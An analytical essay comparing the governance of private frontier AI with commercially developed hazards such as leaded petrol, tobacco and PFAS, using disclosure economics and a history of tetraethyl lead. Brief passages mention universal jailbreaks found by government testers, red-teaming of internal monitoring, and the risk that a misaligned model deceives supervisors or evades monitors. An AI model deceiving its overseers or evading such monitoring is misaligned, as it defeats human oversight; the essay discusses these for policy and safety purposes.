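# Lessons from commercially developed hazardous technologies for governing private frontier AI

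## How hazardous technologies built by firms differ from those built by states

Private companies developed and sold some of the most harmful products of the past century, including leaded petrol, mass-produced cigarettes, industrial chemicals that stay in the body for years, and medicines with dangerous side effects. The governments that eventually regulated these products had not designed them, and much of the evidence about their dangers was in company files. Governments are in a similar position with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), because private companies now build almost all of it. The way officials, scientists and courts dealt with the earlier products is therefore evidence about what to expect with frontier AI, though its quality is uneven.

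A hazard is a property of a product or process that can cause harm, whether or not it has done so yet. The lead in gasoline, for example, was a hazard from the fuel's first day on sale, though measuring the damage took decades.

Writers on AI governance have looked to nuclear weapons for guidance more often than to technologies developed by firms. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Critics of the analogy point out that, among other differences, developers outside the state play a large part in AI. This changes what a government can find out about AI development and what it can stop.

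### Who owns the laboratory

During the Second World War the United States government owned the laboratories and plants of the Manhattan Project, classified the results, and alone decided whether to build and use the bomb. Companies took part as contractors. DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made fissile material federal property and placed technical data about weapons under federal secrecy. A president could order the designers of a new weapon to tell him how much fallout it would produce.

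Later controls on nuclear technology could also target physical materials. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that effective regimes mostly monitor physical assets, because knowledge and software are far harder to control. Dozens of countries could have built or acquired nuclear weapons, but only ten did. State ownership does not fully explain this, because fissile material is also scarce, expensive and fairly easy to detect.

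With a commercial product, the government must get from others the laboratory, the data and the control over whether to proceed that the state already had in the nuclear case. Suppose a health ministry suspects that a solvent causes liver disease. The ministry has no laboratory that works with the solvent, so it must commission its own studies, years behind the manufacturer. The manufacturer may already hold animal tests and its workers' medical records, but to obtain them the ministry must know that they exist and have the legal power to demand them. Meanwhile the solvent is on sale, and the manufacturer didn't ask the ministry before selling it. If the ministry wants to stop the sales, it must defend that decision against a company that earns money every month the solvent stays on the market.

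State ownership did not make the American government a careful developer of nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the nuclear programme in 1947, both promoted nuclear power and regulated it until Congress separated the two roles in 1974. People living downwind of the Nevada test site learned late how much fallout had reached them. When the state is the developer, the government knows what the developer knows, but citizens may know no more than before, or even less, because a state can classify information that a company can only keep confidential.

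Many technologies have been developed by both states and firms. The internet began as ARPANET, a US Defense Department network that linked four university computers in 1969, and became a commercial medium in the early 1990s. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, argues that this public origin left the state with real influence after the firms arrived, because the protocols underneath the commercial web still came from publicly designed frameworks. But public development did not make the internet safe. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), engineers designed the early network for a small community whose members trusted one another, and the commercial internet inherited the security weaknesses of that design. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a graduate student, compromised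 between 5 and 10% of all connected machines within a day, and the underlying weaknesses remained after its author was prosecuted.

AI also has both public and private origins. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay in international law, traces the machine-learning models behind systems like ChatGPT to publicly funded universities. Although the science was largely public, firms assembled the data, models and products with private capital and for commercial ends, as Kim points out. *Silicon Sovereigns* also argues that the divide between public and private power may now matter more than the one between East and West.

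### Five commercial hazards

**Leaded fuel.** Tetraethyl lead is a petrol additive that prevents knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment in an engine. Cars that burn it spread lead through air and soil, where it damages children's developing brains and contributes to heart disease in adults. General Motors researchers identified the additive in 1921, and the company began selling it in 1923, with DuPont as manufacturer. At the time, no federal agency could keep a fuel off the market. The US Public Health Service could study and advise, but only states and cities could impose a ban.

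**Tobacco.** Cigarettes deliver nicotine, which is addictive, in smoke that causes lung cancer, heart disease and other diseases. Tobacco companies mechanised production in the 1880s, long before anyone had good statistics on the health effects of smoking. Several US states restricted sales for a time, but no national regulator had authority over the product itself until Congress gave it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2009.

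Industrial chemicals include many thousands of substances. The best-known recent example is PFAS, a family of compounds that repel water and grease and barely break down in nature. Epidemiologists have linked some of them to kidney cancer, raised cholesterol and weaker responses to vaccines. 3M and DuPont commercialised the first PFAS in the 1940s and 1950s, when American law did not require manufacturers to test new industrial chemicals before selling them. Congress did not pass its first general statute on such chemicals until 1976.

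Drug companies sell products that can injure patients through the same chemistry that helps them, and the injuries range from nausea to birth defects and heart attacks. In this industry, the regulator often existed before the product. Since 1938 the FDA has been able to keep unsafe new drugs off the American market, and since 1962 manufacturers have also had to show that their drugs work. Many European countries had no comparable review until the 1960s.

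Start-ups built the large social media platforms, including Facebook in 2004 and Instagram in 2010, and make their money by selling users' attention to advertisers. The alleged harms include compulsive use, depression and self-harm among teenagers, and researchers still dispute how large they are. When these platforms launched, the US Federal Trade Commission could pursue unfair or deceptive practices, but no agency was responsible for approving or inspecting a platform's design. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 also shielded platforms from most liability for what their users posted.

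### Knowledge, proof and timing

Economists and lawyers call the government's problem an information asymmetry, meaning that the firm knows more about its product's risks than buyers, regulators or the public do. The term covers two different situations. A company may have a damning study and not disclose it. Or it may never have run the study, even though only it has the samples, staff and access to do so cheaply. A law that compels disclosure helps only in the first situation.

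Bommasani and colleagues write that frontier AI laboratories have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks. Kim adds that even the laboratories do not fully understand those capabilities, because they train larger models and then observe what the models can do. A regulator with full access to a company's files would therefore still have the same gaps in knowledge as the company.

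When evidence about a product's safety is missing, the burden of proof decides whether the product can be sold. If critics must prove that a product is dangerous, an untested compound goes on sale, and the likely mistake is that people use something harmful. Requiring the maker to prove safety keeps the compound off the market, so the likely mistake is that people go without something useful. It also gives the maker a strong reason to do the tests, because sales cannot begin until they are done.

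Governments can shift the burden of proving safety without owning the technology. Kim gives the example of genetically modified crops in the 1990s, when states decided who had to demonstrate safety before the crops entered the food supply but built no rival research programmes. That describes the European Union better than the United States, where the FDA relied on voluntary consultation for most such foods.

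Rules also differ in when they apply. The strictest rule before sale is pre-market approval, which bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has judged evidence of its safety, and sometimes of its benefit. The company pays for the evidence and earns nothing from the product until it provides that evidence. But tests before sale involve far fewer people than will use the product. If a drug's side effect injures one user in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 participants has roughly a 74% chance of including no cases. If ten million people then took the drug, it would injure about a thousand of them.

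Firms have duties after sale partly to catch risks that trials before sale miss. A disclosure duty legally requires a firm to tell a regulator or the public what it knows about a risk. An adverse event report is a notice to an authority that harm or a near miss occurred in connection with a product in use. These reports work best for sudden and unusual injuries. They work less well for harms such as a smoker's heart attack, which looks like any other heart attack, so nobody would think to report the cigarette as a possible cause.

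Liability applies last, after somebody is hurt. Under negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care, while strict liability makes it pay however careful it was. If a careful manufacturer sells a kettle that explodes, the buyer bears the loss under negligence and the manufacturer bears it under strict liability. Lawsuits also let each side force the other to hand over internal documents, through a process called discovery. Bommasani and colleagues observe that oversight tends to fall to the courts where legislators have written no specific rules. Liability can also prevent harm if the firm expects to pay, but that expectation is weak when an injury takes thirty years to appear or victims cannot show which product caused it.

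### Who builds frontier AI in December 2026

Three American companies make the strongest models that the public can use. Google's newest model ranked third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis' index on 18 November, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The same two models lead a separate index from the research group Epoch AI, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

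The wider field is almost as commercial. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry, or 91.6%. Academia produced one alone and five jointly with companies. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Epoch AI's staff choose the notable models by hand for technical advance, historical significance or citations, so the percentage describes a curated list rather than all models. The counts also do not measure the strength of a developer's models; Anthropic, for example, made only seven. Still, only a very large selection bias could hide a public laboratory at the frontier. Government institutes test some of the companies' models and safeguards but do not build frontier models.

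Outsiders learn less about each model than they used to. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of 95 models without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems.

The released models are also not the strongest. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe models that the companies' own staff consider too powerful to release. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, and that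 they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to publish and when.

In the 1940s, a discovery of that kind would have been made in a government laboratory. This time, firms made the discovery and told the government. By their own account they behaved well and reported it promptly, and the episode is evidence against assuming that companies always hide bad news. Their account is hard to check, however, because they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

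The sequence of rules before sale, duties after sale and liability after harm also fits unreleased AI models poorly, because a company can use a model without ever selling it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model widely inside the company during the later stages of the model's development. Unlike a drug in a company's freezer, an AI model that writes code and helps to train its successor can harm people outside the company before it has any customers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined American and European rules written or proposed in 2025 and found that they had inherited from product law the idea that risk begins when a product enters the market. Some of the rules do cover internal use, and California's requires confidential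 summaries of the risks. But Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably determine for themselves which internal systems exist or what those systems can do. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must file trial plans and results before and during testing.

Withholding a dangerous model protects the public from its misuse, but it also keeps the model from the users, journalists and independent researchers who find faults in released models. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, considers the second effect more serious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a laboratory may use a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require the laboratory to give the public access to the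 model for at least 90 days before using it this way. The employees in Mills's account fear that kind of release.

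## Why firms test for hazards, and when they disclose them

Economists have modelled both companies that hide bad test results and companies that never run the test. In some early models, under certain conditions, a firm that knows how dangerous its product is will disclose this even if no law requires it.

### The unraveling argument

Suppose five companies make kettles that differ only in the harm they do. The expected harm to a buyer is $10 from the safest kettle, $20, $30 and $40 from the next three, and $50 from the worst. A harmless kettle would be worth $100. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it, but buyers can't tell the kettles apart.

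If no company discloses anything, buyers expect the average harm of $30 and pay $70 for any kettle. The makers of the two safest kettles could charge $90 and $80 by publishing their figures, so they publish. The other three kettles do $40 of harm on average, so their price drops to $60. The safest of these is worth $70, so its maker publishes too. Buyers will then pay only $55 for either of the last two, and the better one is worth $60, so its maker also publishes. Only the maker of the worst kettle stays silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that its kettle is the most harmful.

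Economists call this process unraveling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that it works even with a single seller. In its example, a seller who cannot lie offers a box that might hold anything up to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, buyers should expect an empty box. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) found the same result for a salesman facing a customer or a regulated firm facing a regulator, provided that communication is free and the customer or regulator can tell when information is being withheld.

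*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviewed the evidence, mainly from healthcare, education and finance, and found that unraveling, in which firms disclose voluntarily because buyers assume the worst about those that stay silent, often does not happen. If it did happen reliably for hazards, disclosure duties would add very little to a law against lying.

### Why hidden hazards stay hidden

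Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but buyers of a solvent usually don't know whether its manufacturer has tested it for liver damage. They would be wrong to assume the worst about every silent manufacturer, since some haven't tested. A manufacturer with a bad result can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one that never ran the test.

The argument also applies only to claims that someone can easily check after the sale, such as a diamond's stated weight. No one can easily check a claim that a chemical will not cause cancer in thirty years. Grossman suggested warranties for products whose quality is hard to describe, such as cars, but a warranty works only if the failure is easy to see.

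Buyers must also be suspicious enough of firms that don't disclose. In a laboratory game in Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), players who could choose whether to share private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the players on the other side were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, unless they received repeated feedback. Smokers and solvent users get hardly any such feedback, because the harm arrives decades later. In the theoretical model in Daughety and Reinganum's *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (2006), even a small fraction of customers who always assume a product is safe raises the profits of both safer and less safe firms and weakens the incentive to disclose.

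### A duty to disclose can discourage testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) drops the assumption that firms know their own risks. In its model, a firm learns how harmful its product is only if it pays for a test, and the cost of testing varies by firm. Buyers know the range of possible harms but cannot see which firms have tested.

Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests must publish the result, so buyers can infer that a firm with no published result has not tested. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm with no published result may have never tested, or it may be withholding a bad result. Buyers therefore expect more harm from its product than from the average product, but less than from one with a published bad result, so a firm with a bad result benefits from withholding it.

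An example shows the effect on testing. A product is worth $100 to every buyer before accounting for harm, and the expected harm is equally likely to be $10 or $50. An untested product sells for $70.

With mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests will sell its product for $90 after a good result and $50 after a bad one. The average is $70, the same as the firm would have earned without testing, so no firm will pay for the test.

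If firms can hide bad results and half of them test, then out of every four firms, on average, two have not tested, one has a good result and publishes it, and one has a bad result and hides it. The three products without published results have expected harms of $30, $30 and $50, an average of $36.67, so each sells for $63.33. A firm that tests has an even chance of earning $90 or $63.33, which averages $76.67. That is $13.33 more than it would earn without testing, before subtracting the cost of the test. Half the firms will therefore test if the test costs less than $13.33 for half of them.

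The gain is only $10 when almost no other firms test. It rises to $20 when every firm does, because the market has then unraveled, meaning buyers know that any firm that stays silent has a bad result.

Polinsky and Shavell therefore find that a duty to disclose makes firms reveal more of what they know but can reduce how much they learn, so society can be better off with or without such a duty.

In the example, though, the extra testing is a waste. Everybody buys the product whatever the result, and the average price across all firms is still $70, so the firms that test gain only at the expense of those that stay silent. In the working-paper version of the study, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) discuss an earlier model by Shavell in which mandatory disclosure is always better, essentially because sellers capture the product's whole value to buyers, as they do in the example.

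In the full model, some buyers value the product more than others. A good test result attracts more customers, who get some of the benefit. If π(h) is the firm's profit when buyers expect harm h, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]) to the firm, which is the average profit over all possible results minus the profit at average harm. This value was zero in the example, where profit falls dollar for dollar with expected harm. In the full model it is positive but usually less than the test's value to society. When demand is a straight line, it is exactly half.

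Letting firms hide bad results is a crude way to reward them for testing more, because the public benefits only when the additional tests produce good results. That is a poor tradeoff for a product that might kill people, and Polinsky and Shavell could not give a simple rule for when voluntary disclosure is better than mandatory disclosure.

### Repairs and required tests

Now suppose the firm can reduce the harm from $50 to $10 with a repair that costs $25. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm with a bad result makes the repair, sells the product for $90 and keeps $65. A firm that tests then keeps $77.50 on average, which is $7.50 more than if it had not tested, even though it must publish every result.

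| | Without a test | After a good result | After a bad result | Gain from testing, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure | $70 | $90 | $50 | $0 |
| Voluntary disclosure, half of firms test | $63.33 | $90 | $63.33, result hidden | $13.33 |
| Mandatory disclosure, repair available | $70 | $90 | $65 after paying for the repair | $7.50 |

The repair must be fairly cheap, because no firm would make one that cost more than the $40 of harm it prevents, and firms would again have no reason to test. The duty to disclose still matters when a repair exists. If few firms test and they may hide bad results, a product with no disclosed results sells for nearly $70, so a firm that finds the larger harm earns more by hiding it than by making the repair, which would leave it with $65.

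Where no cheap repair exists, the government can require firms to test for the hazard. Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if regulators could control testing perfectly, but regulators do not know enough to do that, and a required test covers only the hazard they thought of. American rules at the time required bicycle makers to test brakes with a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not with a heavier rider, and not to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not the toxicity of the smoke.

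Drug companies have spent far more on developing drugs, which they could not sell without test results, than on monitoring them after approval. The 2006 working paper cites an estimate that biopharmaceutical companies spent $51.3 billion on research and development in 2005, most of it on product testing. The twenty largest drug makers spent about $800 million on monitoring the safety of approved drugs in 2003. The gap suggests how much a testing requirement can matter, although the figures cover different years and groups of companies, and research also produces new drugs to sell.

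### Liability and harm to strangers

Under strict liability, Polinsky and Shavell's two disclosure rules have the same effect. Buyers in the example would pay $100 whatever they knew about the risk, because the firm would compensate them for any harm. After compensation, the firm would keep $90 or $50 depending on the risk, whether or not it disclosed the test result, so it would gain nothing by hiding a bad one. It would also make the $25 repair to avoid $40 in compensation. Negligence liability changes much less, because a firm that takes the care courts expect pays no compensation, so buyers still bear the harm and need the information.

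The result for strict liability assumes that injured people can identify the cause, win their cases and collect full damages. When they can't do all three, disclosure matters again. Daughety and Reinganum likewise concluded that the choice between mandatory disclosure and reliance on liability depends on how much of the harm the firm has to pay for.

All these models also assume that the person harmed is the customer. If the $10 or $50 of harm fell on strangers, and the firm were not liable, the product would sell for $100 whether or not anyone had tested it, even if a bad result were published. No firm would buy the repair for commercial reasons. Some of the most serious harms that people fear from frontier AI would fall on people who are not customers. For example, an AI-assisted attack could take down the computers of a hospital that is not a customer of the company that made the model.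 Disclosure can still help in such a case, but only if it leads someone other than the customer to act, such as a regulator, an investor or the hospital's own security staff.

### What AI companies have to look for

The new laws on frontier AI require companies to assess dangers but largely let them choose how. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to publish a safety framework, which sets out the model capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. According to Charnock and colleagues, the framework must also cover catastrophic risk from models that the company uses internally, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. The European Union's code of practice calls for information on how a model has been used, including in developing and evaluating other models. But neither the Californian law nor the European code specifies what companies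 should disclose about internal use. A developer could probably comply without running the most expensive test or the one most likely to embarrass it.

Companies do run many tests that no law specifies, and the cost of repair helps to explain why. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found ways around the filters, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen the filters, which is cheap compared with abandoning a model. A company would have a much weaker commercial reason to test whether a model deceives the people supervising it if the only remedy were to retrain the model.

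Some of the benefit of testing and repair also goes to other companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a provider that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses its reputation. The provider can recover some, but not necessarily all, of the value of a safer model through its fees, so it may invest too little in safety. In Tsoy's analysis, a minimum safety requirement raises investment in safety, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. The analysis covers errors with limited consequences, not catastrophic risks.

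AI also differs from the kettles in that a worrying test result can help advertise the product. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and that it would at first limit the strongest of those capabilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) discusses this alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public, which require them to reassure governments and impress investors at the same time. A model that is very good at breaking into computers is probably also very good at programming, so investors may welcome a result that worries a regulator. This gives companies a reason to test for dangerous capabilities and publish what they find, but no similar reason to publish evidence that their own monitoring failed.

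### What they publish about internal models

Companies' voluntary disclosures about internal models roughly fit this pattern. They are useful, but the companies chose which facts to disclose. In the examples that Charnock and colleagues collected, Anthropic disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview for misaligned behaviour before using it widely inside the company, and that staff reported a fourfold average gain in productivity. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. OpenAI has also described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment.

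Charnock and colleagues propose a fuller report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its internal models changes significantly. They give highest priority to reporting the behaviours the company watches for and how it plans to respond, the differences in ability between its internal and public models, the safeguards on internal use, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews.

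Charnock and colleagues also recognise the danger that Polinsky and Shavell identified. Companies that must publish what they find about their own governance may avoid looking too closely. Charnock and colleagues would therefore limit public reports to summaries and send sensitive details to regulators or to a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a company's models or examines its safety practices. They cite David Rein of the evaluator METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has since examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint risk report.

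Confidential review is a sensible compromise. Like voluntary disclosure, it makes a bad result less damaging to the company, but someone outside still sees the result. But a company can refuse access or show the evaluator only part of what it has. Polinsky and Shavell assumed that no private auditor could certify that a firm had *not* run a test, because only the state can compel testimony under oath. METR can't compel testimony either, so it can't certify that an AI company has not run a test.

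Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since their published frameworks create a written record that others can later hold against them. That record gives a company good reason not to write something false, but much less reason to run a test whose result it would rather not know.

### Disclosures that could help attackers

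AI companies can also have a good reason to keep quiet, because details of an internal monitoring system could help a thief or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues would let companies publish how they train models to behave well but share the details of specific safeguards only with trusted reviewers. Like the buyers in Polinsky and Shavell's model, outsiders then cannot tell why a company is silent. It may be protecting a safeguard or its reputation, so a careless company can withhold information without revealing its carelessness.

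When a firm discloses a hazard can depend heavily on whether anyone is exposed to it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither finding affected a system in use, and the company published both.

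Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography already in use before disclosing them publicly. On 2 December the National Security Agency publicly advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses. On 5 December the companies disclosed the weaknesses and confirmed that their discoveries had prompted the warning. According to the joint statement that Anthropic published, they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

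Security researchers often disclose software flaws in this order, telling those who can fix a flaw before they tell everyone else. The order is reasonable here too, because publishing the method would have helped attackers while the vulnerable systems were still running. But a software company can often patch a flaw within weeks, whereas replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, so the public may wait a long time for the details.

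The partial disclosure caused confusion. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reported that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or explained whether the findings merely weaken them or break them completely. Without these details, people online guessed that RSA, a widely used encryption method, had been broken, or that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, described a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the companies and the government coordinated their statements.

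The public assumed the worst about what it had not been told, which is the rational response under the unraveling argument. The companies responded with a joint statement ruling out the worst possibilities, much as the seller in Grossman's example might promise that a box holds at least six apples. But almost nobody outside the companies and governments can check the joint statement, whereas a buyer can open the box and count the apples.

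The episode is weak evidence about how AI companies treat hazards in their own products. The flaws were in mathematics that other people had relied on for years, and finding them made the models look powerful rather than defective. Disclosure still carried some risk for the companies, and Johnson noted that they used the statement to argue against restrictions on cryptographic research by American AI firms. They also had time to prepare. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, while other organisations must plan the same move without knowing which of their algorithms are weak.

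## Leaded fuel and research paid for by the maker

American drivers could buy leaded petrol from 1923 until 1996. For about forty of those years, scientists paid by its makers did nearly all the research on its safety. The companies rarely had to suppress findings, because few others were studying the question.

### Warnings before the first sale

In 1922, while General Motors was preparing to sell tetraethyl lead as a fuel additive, several scientists, including Reid Hunt of Harvard, Yandell Henderson of Yale and the chemist Charles Kraus, warned its researchers about the compound. Kraus had worked with tetraethyl lead for years, and it had killed a member of his dissertation committee. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), a history that draws on company and government archives, quotes his description of it as "a creeping and malicious poison".

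The US Public Health Service also asked whether the fuel might be a serious menace to public health. Thomas Midgley, who ran the General Motors fuel laboratory, replied in December that the company had thought about the problem very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". The fuel went on sale two months later.

In March 1923 Midgley estimated that the additive could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year, which implies sales of 1.2 billion gallons. The additive for each gallon cost about a penny.

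The lead additive first killed the workers who made it. Between batches they had to open the reaction vessels and scrape out half-molten lead with shovels and boots while breathing concentrated vapour. Historians' counts of the dead differ, and Kovarik gives two. On the lower count, seven men died between September 1923 and autumn 1924 at the General Motors plant in Dayton, Ohio, and DuPont's works in southern New Jersey, and five more died within a week in October 1924 at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery, near New York. The higher count is seven dead at Bayway, ten at DuPont and two at Dayton. The lower figure for Bayway is better supported, because newspapers reported a fifth death there at the time and a General Motors lawyer also spoke of five.

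Nobody outside the companies had connected the earlier deaths. But the Bayway men had hallucinated and become violent before they died, and the story made front pages around the world. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of the fuel. On 30 October Midgley poured a liquid over his hands in front of reporters to try to show that it was harmless, and said workers had been injured because they ignored instructions.

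The next day the US Bureau of Mines published a study of animals that had breathed exhaust from engines burning leaded petrol. It described the danger of lead accumulating in the streets as "seemingly remote". General Motors had paid for the study under a contract that let it control the results and when they were released, and after the Bayway deaths it told the government that it was time to publish. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and an authority on industrial poisoning, pointed out that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up. The experiment therefore largely left out one of the main ways people living near traffic would take in lead.

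General Motors had also offered Henderson research work on the additive, but he refused because he wanted more freedom of investigation than the company would allow. Contracts of this kind influence results even if nobody falsifies anything, because researchers who insist on independence turn the work down.

### The Kehoe rule

By 1925 the additive belonged to the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up the year before to sell it. The makers suspended sales on 5 May, and on 20 May the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, held a conference in Washington with more than 100 representatives of industry, labour and public health. According to the proceedings quoted in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998), Cumming opened by acknowledging that the Public Health Service had no power over interstate shipments of the fuel, even if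 it turned out to injure the public.

The critics knew from centuries of experience that lead was a poison, but they had no measurements of how leaded exhaust affected people in the street. Most of the data at the conference came from the companies or from the Bureau of Mines study.

Robert Kehoe, a physician whom General Motors had hired a year earlier to investigate the poisonings in its plants, then said that distribution would stop "from that moment" if anyone could show that "an actual hazard exists" from handling the fuel or from its exhaust. Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful material on the basis of opinion. The historian Alan Loeb later named this the Kehoe rule.

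The offer placed the burden of proof on the critics and let the company decide whether their evidence was good enough. No one could enforce the promise. Touart, the medical director of a New York hospital, proposed instead that Ethyl withhold the fuel until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous, but the conference did not adopt his proposal.

Nriagu, following Loeb, argues that Ethyl could not lose under the Kehoe rule. If the fuel was harmless, the company had been right to sell it. If it was harmful, proving that would take a long time, and until then the public would suffer while the company kept the revenue.

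Kehoe's demand for data had some merit, since Touart's rule would also have kept some harmless products off the market. But Kehoe's rule set no deadline for collecting the data and provided no money for anyone independent of the company to collect it.

The companies also argued, knowing it was untrue, that they had no alternative to tetraethyl lead. Midgley had told chemists in April that it was the only available material that could prevent knocking. At the conference, Frank Howard of Ethyl called it a gift from heaven. But in a 1922 paper Midgley had described alcohol and benzene as known remedies for knocking, and Standard Oil was already selling a benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington. Four months after the conference, Howard wrote to Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, that such blends prevented knocking at least as well as Ethyl's petrol.

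Lead had a real advantage over alcohol because a few grams treated a gallon, whereas alcohol had to make up 10 to 20% of the fuel. Ethyl also owned the patents on using lead in petrol, while anyone could blend in alcohol. Benzene was not a safe substitute because it causes leukaemia. An honest comparison of the options would have been difficult, and the conference did not attempt one. According to a newspaper account that Kovarik quotes, the organisers had planned to hear from people with rival additives but decided at the last minute that the subject was outside the conference's scope. They closed the conference after one day instead of the expected four or five.

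### The study that nobody continued

The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint a committee of medical experts and to pay for its investigation entirely out of public funds. Although it was publicly funded, the committee still depended on company data.

The committee reviewed a study of garage and filling-station workers in Cincinnati and Dayton, which found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious signs of lead poisoning. The committee relied on a test by Ethyl's own laboratory to estimate everyone else's exposure. Ethyl's chemists could not find 70% of the lead in the exhaust and concluded it must have stayed in the engine. They found half of the rest in the crankcase oil, which left only 15% to reach the air. Kovarik objects that the engine ran for just 1,000 hours and that lead would settle in it only at first.

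Hunt, who was on the committee, used these figures, the only ones available, to make a "very tentative" estimate that traffic would expose people to an average of 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. When the Public Health Service measured the air of three cities in 1961, it found between 1.4 and 25 micrograms, at least 70 times as much. Traffic had grown enormously by then, which explains part of the gap. Hunt had warned General Motors about the additive in 1922, so his low estimate probably didn't come from sympathy with the company.

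In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for banning the fuel. It also warned that wider use might create very different conditions and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and it said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". Committee member C. E. A. Winslow recommended a continued search for additives that contained less toxic metals or no metals at all.

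The Public Health Service declined to pay for further studies, following Kehoe's advice that they continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned". Ethyl adopted the committee's safety measures for workers, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead.

### One laboratory

The lead industry built and equipped a laboratory for Kehoe at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of the research there and paid Kehoe's salary, except for one dollar a year from the university. Kehoe directed the laboratory while also serving as a professor at the university and as Ethyl's medical director. Kehoe once described the laboratory as "the only source of new information on this subject".

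Much of its work concerned how the body handles lead. Volunteers ate or breathed measured amounts, some of them for years, while the researchers recorded how much they retained. Kehoe concluded that lead in the body was natural, that people excreted about as much as they took in, and that lead did no harm below a threshold, which the laboratory put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood in adults and 60 in children. The official limit for children fell to 40 in 1972, and to 10 by the early 1990s.

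Kehoe had collected real data on how much lead makes a person visibly ill, but they were little help in assessing slow damage to a child's brain. Lead from industry was already everywhere, so Kehoe had no uncontaminated people to compare against and assumed that the levels common in modern bodies were natural.

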